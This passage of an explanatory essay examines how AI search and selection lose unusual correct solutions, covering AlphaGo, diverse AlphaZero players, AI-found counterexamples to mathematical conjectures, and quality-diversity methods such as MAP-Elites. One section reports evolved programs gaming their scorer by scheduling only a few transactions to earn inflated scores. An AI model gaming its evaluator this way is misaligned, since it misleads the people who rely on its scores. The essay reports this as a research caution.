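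But the prior of move 78 cannot be the whole explanation. According to 9to5Google, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the mistake came at move 79 but that AlphaGo's assessment reflected it only around move 87. Lee had played move 78 well before then, so its prior no longer mattered. Either the scorer misjudged the resulting positions, or the important continuations also had low priors and the search reached them too late, but the public accounts do not show which.

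Move 78 also may not have been strictly correct. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reviewed the game with KataGo, a later program, which kept a comfortable lead for AlphaGo's side in the continuation. The move worked against AlphaGo, but a stronger opponent could apparently have answered it.

David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said after the game that such weaknesses were hard to find through internal evaluations alone, according to beSUCCESS. A program that practises against versions of itself rarely faces a move to which they all assign a low probability.

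### Ten chess players instead of one

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested whether a team of differing players would solve positions that a single player misses. Their ten players share one neural network, and an extra input tells the network which player to be. Player 0 earns a reward only for the result of the game. The other nine also earn a diversity reward, based on where their pieces usually stand:

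(1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψ_i − ψ_j).

Here φ describes the current board, ψ_i is the average board in player i's games, ψ_j is the same average for its most similar teammate, and d is the distance between the two averages. While d is below a target ℓ, a player is rewarded for reaching positions typical of its own games but not of its teammate's. The reward is zero at the target and changes sign beyond it, which draws the players back together. This limits the incentive to play badly just to be different. The team played the same total number of training games as a single AlphaZero.

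The researchers tested the players on puzzles that are difficult for chess programs, with 100 million simulations per position. Each player proposed a move, and a rule then chose one player without knowing the solution. The rule takes all players whose estimated value is close to the highest and picks the lowest of them, as a guard against overestimates. The table shows the gain over player 0 in percentage points:

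| Puzzle set | Number of puzzles | Player chosen by the rule | At least one player correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS | about 1,000 | +0.4 | +2.6 |
| Challenge | 15 | 0 | +11.1 |
| Penrose | 53 | −0.6 | +4.4 |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | +9.2 | +15.8 |
| Lichess | about 500 | +1.7 | +2.5 |

The last column also appears to use player 0 as its baseline, although the paper's wording is ambiguous. On that reading, the team's more varied candidates included solutions to about 32 more Hard Talkchess puzzles than player 0 solved, and the rule picked a correct player for about 18 of them. On the Challenge and Penrose sets, the team also found extra solutions, but the rule gained nothing from them. Each puzzle has a definite solution, so losing these solutions at the selection stage was a scoring error.

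The results come from one trained team, and two of the puzzle sets are small. In a separate test with a smaller version, the team solved more Lichess puzzles than player 0 did with the same number of searches using different random seeds, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

In another experiment, a smaller version of AlphaZero solved 3.6% of the Penrose puzzles, which include positions designed to mislead computers. It solved 96% after researchers had it start practice games from these positions, without showing it the solutions. This suggests that a single player fails because such positions rarely or never come up in its own games, even though it can learn to judge them. A learned scorer may underrate an unusual solution for the same reason.

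The team was also stronger in ordinary play. Player 0 scored 54.3% against AlphaZero over a set of unbalanced openings, and choosing a player for each opening raised the score to 57.2%. Zahavy and colleagues chose the player using results from other games with the same opening, which is much better information than a scorer normally has about a new problem.

### An approach that showed no early progress

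Recent discoveries in mathematics are stronger evidence that selection doesn't always remove unusual solutions. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A rescaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is fixed and greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

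Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked and simplified the proof. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues also discuss why people had missed it. The grid corresponds to a simple number system, the Gaussian integers. The obvious generalisation is to choose one richer system and take more and more points from it. Sawin explains that every such system gives the same rate of growth as the grid, so nothing suggests that a better choice would help. The model instead used a sequence of increasingly complex systems. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had considered that approach but found it daunting.

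A search that kept only steps with visible progress might well have pruned this idea. OpenAI states that it had not set the model up to search through proof strategies, so apparently no separate scorer was discarding its partial ideas. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reports that the model put most of its effort into looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. It moved quickly through many ideas and then worked out the decisive one methodically.

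If OpenAI trained this model with RLVR, the training did not stop it from pursuing an approach that experts considered unpromising. But the proof was unusual mainly in its direction. It used existing tools, and Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes a group of suitable experts would have found a counterexample if asked to look for one.

### A counterexample that is easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that send one point to another by polynomial formulas. A certain determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If this determinant is a constant other than zero, the map is reversible within a small region around each point. The conjecture was that the map must also be reversible as a whole. A counterexample in three dimensions appeared in July 2026, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal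 Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map made of three polynomials in three variables, the highest of degree seven. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. Anyone can confirm this with a short calculation, but finding the map is much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) calls such a map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". Three polynomials of degree seven have up to 120 coefficients each, but their Jacobian determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one (Tao's post prints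 1,299), and all of them must be zero.

Mathematicians later found a structure that helps explain the example. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If the cubic has three different linear factors, any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so the product alone does not identify the original pair. But with a suitable restriction on the pairs, a small change cannot turn one of these factorisations into another, so the multiplication is locally reversible. Tao's post shows how to turn this into the counterexample. The explanation came after the discovery, so it does not show how Fable found the map.

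In both problems, a correct answer was easy to recognise once it was written out in full. That protects a finished solution from a scorer that gives unfamiliar methods low scores, but not an idea that the model abandons halfway. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who used GPT-5.2 on other Erdős problems, found that it made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. This is only an anecdote, but it resembles the puzzle experiment in which a model could still finish solutions that it no longer started.

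### Why these cases give no rate

One surprising correct output is enough to refute the claim that selection removes all of them, but we can infer little from it about how many are lost. If 20 discoveries were published, there could have been 20 unusual correct outputs, for a survival rate of 100%, or 2,000, for a rate of 1%.

Counting the problems attempted helps only partly. Quanta Magazine reports that a Google DeepMind agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. That count does not show whether the agent had a workable idea for any of the other 344 and dropped it. OpenAI also measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation, but it chose that problem because a model had already solved it.

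Systems often delete the candidates they reject. After each move, AlphaGo kept the part of its search below the move it had played and deleted the rest. People learned that it had not prepared for move 78 because its opponent played it. When a system overlooks a proof or program that nobody else writes, only an audit of its rejected outputs could reveal the loss.

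## Quality-diversity search: selecting within types instead of overall

Best-of-N and beam search rank all candidates together, so a rare solution has to outscore the best versions of the common ones. *Quality-diversity search* sorts candidates into types and keeps the best of each, so an unusual candidate is compared only with others like it. The first valid candidate of a new type is always kept, whereas stochastic selection in beam search keeps some lower-scoring candidates only by chance.

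### A search that ignored its goal

Quality-diversity search grew out of *novelty search*, which uses no quality score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, chooses some as parents and makes altered copies of them. In the ordinary version, a network was more likely to become a parent if its robot finished close to the goal. But some dead ends were near the goal, and the correct route first led away from it, so a robot partway along that route scored worse than one stuck in a dead end.

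Novelty search instead scored each robot by how far it finished from where others had finished:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i),

where μ_1, …, μ_k are the k nearest final positions in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that had reached new places. The goal had no influence on the choice of parents. The program only checked whether a robot had happened to reach it.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random choice of parents |
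|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 attempts on average, while the ordinary search needed 56,334. The distance score failed because it was a poor guide to which unfinished attempts would succeed, even though it contained no measurement error. The early step scores in a beam search have much the same problem.

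The last row shows the weakness of selecting for novelty alone. With two walls gone, a robot could always finish somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that novelty search works badly when there are very many possible behaviors, and that this led to many proposals for combining it with a quality score.

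### MAP-Elites, step by step

Their own algorithm, MAP-Elites, does this with a grid:

1. The user chooses a quality score and a few *descriptors*, the features that define a candidate's type. For a robot design, the score might be speed and the descriptors height and weight.
2. The user divides each descriptor into ranges. Ten ranges of height and ten of weight give 100 cells.
3. The program generates some random candidates, scores them and puts each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps only the best.
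4. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there.
5. It scores the copy and works out which cell it belongs in, which may not be its parent's. The copy takes the place if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate. The program then returns to step 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to the geometry problem from the beginning, and each method has its own cell:

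| Cell | Scores | Kept by a plain top four | Kept by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Trigonometry | 0.90, 0.71 | none | 0.90 |
| Similar triangles | 0.84, 0.60 | none | 0.84 |
| Reflection | 0.52 | none | 0.52 |

The four highest-scoring solutions overall are all coordinate solutions. If the model rewrites the reflection solution and the new version scores 0.70, it replaces the old one, even though eight of the original ten solutions score higher. The search would discard a new coordinate solution that scored 0.95.

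If all ten solutions are correct, the reflection's share rises from 10% to 25%, a survival ratio of 2.5, while the ratio for coordinates is 0.5. Selection by cell therefore changes the generator's mix by giving every type the same share, however rare the type was.

The *QD-score* is the sum of the best score found in each cell, which is 3.22 for selection by cell and 0.96 for the top four. *Archive coverage*, which is unrelated to the coverage calculated from pass@k, is the share of fillable cells that contain a candidate. It is 100% for selection by cell and 25% for the top four. As long as scores aren't negative, neither measure can fall during a search, because only a better candidate can replace the one in a cell. A high QD-score can come from many mediocre candidates, since 20 cells at 0.5 add up to the same total as 10 cells at 1.

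Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to detect patterns in both halves of a tiny image. With equal numbers of evaluations, it filled more cells than random sampling or an evolutionary algorithm that selected on score alone. It also found better single networks than the evolutionary algorithm. They traced the lineages of four good networks, which ran through many distant parts of the grid. A mediocre candidate of one type can be the ancestor of an excellent one of another type, and keeping only the top four candidates overall would discard the ancestor and so lose its descendant too. They presented these results as preliminary.

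### A repertoire for a damaged robot

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used this kind of search to prepare a six-legged robot for unforeseen injuries. The descriptors were the fractions of time each leg spent on the ground, with five levels per leg, which makes 15,625 cells. After simulating millions of gaits, the program had stored about 13,000, which filled roughly 83% of the grid.

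When the robot slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures the real speed, and adjusts its predictions for that gait and similar ones. It stops when a gait it has tried exceeds 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait. The table gives speeds in metres per second, with medians for the repertoire:

| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait | Gait found in the repertoire |
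|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The robot typically recovered from damage in about a minute and eight trials. When it lost a leg, some of the gaits that had hardly used that leg still worked well. A search for the fastest gait of an intact robot would have had no mechanism for keeping them.

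The table compares the repertoire with one fixed gait, so it doesn't separate the benefit of sorting gaits by type from the benefit of having thousands to try. Cully and colleagues did find that a standard learning method never found a working gait when it searched the 36 raw gait settings without the map. In a follow-up, *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016), robots recovered most of their walking ability among obstacles without human help.

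### Language models as judge and sorter

A program can measure how long a robot's foot touches the ground, but not whether a story is a romance. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) therefore used language models both to write texts and to judge them. One model wrote a new text after reading a few examples from the archive. Another judged the text's quality by the probability of answering "yes" to a question about it. That model also judged the text's type, for instance by the probabilities of calling a story about a spy and a politician "romance" or "horror".

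This gave significantly higher QD-scores than any alternative in 2,000 attempts, based on the model's own ratings. The researchers and some colleagues then rated samples without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | QD-score from human ratings | Average human quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Repeated prompting with the same varied examples | 0.767 | 4.13 |
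| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 |

The search clearly beat selecting on quality alone, but people saw almost no advantage over repeatedly prompting with a few handwritten examples that already covered the range.

In a second test, GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them and sorted them into a grid of five genres and five tones. The search reached a QD-score of 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for 200 ordinary requests for a poem. It still left some cells empty, including cells for limericks. When the researchers told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for, the search filled more of the grid, but it did about as well as the much simpler method of asking for a good poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone each time. Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if you can move directly to any cell. The search is most useful for types that a program can recognise but a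 model cannot produce on request.

### Separate populations in program search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems, use a language model to edit programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. FunSearch divides its programs into *islands*. Each island evolves separately, but strong candidates sometimes migrate to a neighbouring island, and copies of strong candidates from the whole population periodically replace everything on the weakest islands (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025, *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*).

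AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, but its developers give no further details, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes. In OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, every island has its own grid. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine algorithms in the same way, uses program length and difference from the rest of the population as descriptors.

An island protects an unusual program from competition with higher-scoring programs on other islands, but only temporarily, because a reset discards whatever was distinctive about a weak island. Two islands can also develop the same idea.

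Islands seem to help. Lee and colleagues evolved travel plans instead of programs, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. A search with four islands solved 87.5% of the hardest trip-planning problems, and one with a single population solved 77.4%, with 800 candidates each. To refill weak islands, they also had a language model pick five good, substantially different plans from the top 15, instead of copying the five highest-scoring ones. That raised success on another benchmark, TravelPlanner, from 91.1% to 95.6%, or eight more problems out of 180. In *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026), a version without islands made no progress for 160 iterations.

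### Is it better than sampling at the same cost?

Those tests compare one evolutionary search with another. Lee and colleagues also ran best-of-N with up to 800 independent plans. The table gives success rates, with average cost per problem in brackets.

| Task | Best-of-N | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 55.6% ($0.47) | 95.6% ($0.29) |
| Trip planning | 77.2% ($0.10) | 96.2% ($0.17) |
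| Meeting planning | 69.4% ($0.39) | 85.0% ($0.52) |

These gains are large, but the evolutionary search also received written comments on which constraints each plan had broken, and best-of-N did not. Some TravelPlanner constraints, such as returning to the starting city, aren't in the task description. Adding the comments raised success on TravelPlanner from 76.1% to 91.1%, so they contributed much more to the gain than the varied refill did.

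In program search the advantage is often small. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a sophisticated open-source system, on four of them. A slightly more elaborate method matched or beat it on six. This method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, and used their scores only to make the final choice. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense.

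A selection rule can only keep types of solution that the problem's formulation allows, and reformulating one of the nine problems helped more than any search method did. Every method improved that problem's known bound, where lower is better, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers widened the class of functions that programs could search, every method reached 0.3482.

Many comparisons count proposals (candidate programs), which favours evolution because its prompts include earlier programs and are therefore longer. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), for example, allows 64 proposals per run and finds that evolution keeps improving while plain prompting soon stalls. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 600 runs and found that one evolutionary proposal used about as many tokens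 as six independent samples.

They then compared three evolutionary methods with sampling on five tasks at equal token cost. Of the 15 combinations of method and task, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 and was slightly behind in one. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle such that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Repeatedly editing a good program kept improving the results there. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so a larger token budget might have widened its lead.

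An archive may also be unnecessary. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) repeatedly samples edits to the best verified program so far, and presents this as better than both repeated sampling and evolution. However, *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system needed a MAP-Elites archive, among other components, to surpass AlphaEvolve's published result for packing 32 circles into a square.

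These comparisons judge a method by its single best program. If an archive also produced more *different* good programs, they would not detect it.

### When an unusual type ends up in the wrong cell

Sorting by type protects an unusual solution only if the descriptors separate it from the common ones. Two programs of the same length can use different ideas, and a grid based on length would keep only one. CodeEvolve's recommended descriptors are a program's score and its running time, which are even weaker indicators of the idea behind it.

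Lehman and Stanley tested what happens when descriptors merge different behaviours. When they divided the hard maze into a 4 × 4 grid and treated all robots in the same square as identical, novelty search still solved it but took about three times as long. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, just 11 of 40 runs succeeded. The grid merges only nearby robots, but distance can give robots in opposite corners the same description, so a robot in a dead end could prevent one on the correct route from counting as new.

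The number of cells grows quickly as a grid gets finer. Six descriptors with five levels each already gave Cully and colleagues' robot over 15,000 cells, and writing millions of candidates to fill them would take a language model a lot of computation. The user also has to think of every important descriptor in advance. Bradley and colleagues point out that a search for stories across genres won't explore first-person and third-person narration unless someone asks for it.

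A learned descriptor also makes mistakes. If a language model has seen few reflection arguments, it may label one "coordinates" because the solution mentions points and axes. In the worked example, the search would then discard the reflection solution, which scored 0.52, in favor of the coordinate solution, which scored 0.96, and leave the reflection cell empty.

The opposite mistake is to fill an archive with near-duplicates. *QD-Rec* (2026) evolves recommendations and uses a language model to judge whether each new entry is novel. The archive kept growing, but its diversity, measured with embeddings, hardly changed after about 100 evaluations. According to the paper, the new entries were distinct ideas within a range the archive already covered. That could be right, since average similarity is a poor detector of rare ideas, but the archive's size doesn't show whether its entries are distinct.

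### The scorer still decides inside each cell

Selection by cell removes the effect of one kind of scorer error. If the scorer gives every reflection solution 0.3 less than it deserves, their order within the cell stays the same and the best one survives. But selection by cell doesn't help if the scorer rejects all of them as invalid, because the cell then stays empty, or if the scorer prefers a fluent but flawed reflection argument to a terse and correct one.

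False positives can spread through an archive too. In Oved and colleagues' token study, one program scored five times the baseline on a scheduling task by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick. A grid based on code length could protect such programs in one cell after another. Longer searches are more likely to find them. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the expected best score of one method on a similar task rose from 4,766 with one run to 21,277 with forty, because two of the forty had found programs that scheduled only one transaction out of 100. Bradley and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their texts, where the model's ratings agreed less well with people's at the very top of the scale.

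Many cells will also hold poor candidates, because an empty cell keeps the first candidate that reaches it, whatever its quality. The reflection with 0.52 may be wrong. A user could discard everything below 0.6, but a single threshold for all types puts the reflection back in competition with the other types, so any unfair deduction from its score counts against it again.

The same happens if the system has to give one answer in the end. Choosing the highest score in the archive returns the coordinate solution, at 0.96, as best-of-10 would. The team of diverse chess players had this problem. Between them, the players solved more puzzles than the team did when the selection rule chose one player's answer. The six-legged robot avoided it because it could test each gait by walking.

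### When the extra cost pays

Suppose a system has room for four candidate solutions. Four solutions that use coordinates share one plan, so they are either all right, with probability 0.6, or all wrong. Four solutions by different methods are each right with probability 0.4, independently of one another. The varied set contains a correct answer 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), and the uniform set 60% of the time. Variety therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 87% if a proof checker or an expert can pick out the correct solution, but lowers it to 40% if the system picks one of the four at random.

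An unreliable scorer therefore justifies keeping several types only if a better check follows. That check can be slow or expensive because it examines only a few candidates instead of thousands. An abstention could have its own cell, so that it reaches the final check even though an ordinary answer scorer would rank it below every guess.

No final check is needed when many answers are acceptable and the user can see several. For an ambiguous question about trains to Portland, one cell for Oregon and one for Maine would keep both readings. The archive can also supply training data. Replay of stored solutions already works similarly, and *EliteReplay* (2026) uses quality-diversity search to preserve different solutions during reinforcement learning.

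Selecting within types is most useful when conditions change, because today's scores are then a poor guide to which candidate will be needed. For each major bridge, a delivery planner might store a route that avoids it, even though all of these routes are slower than the usual one. Storing them is worthwhile if bridges close often, or if there is no time to search for a new route when one closes. If the planner can compute a new route in seconds, it can wait until a bridge closes.
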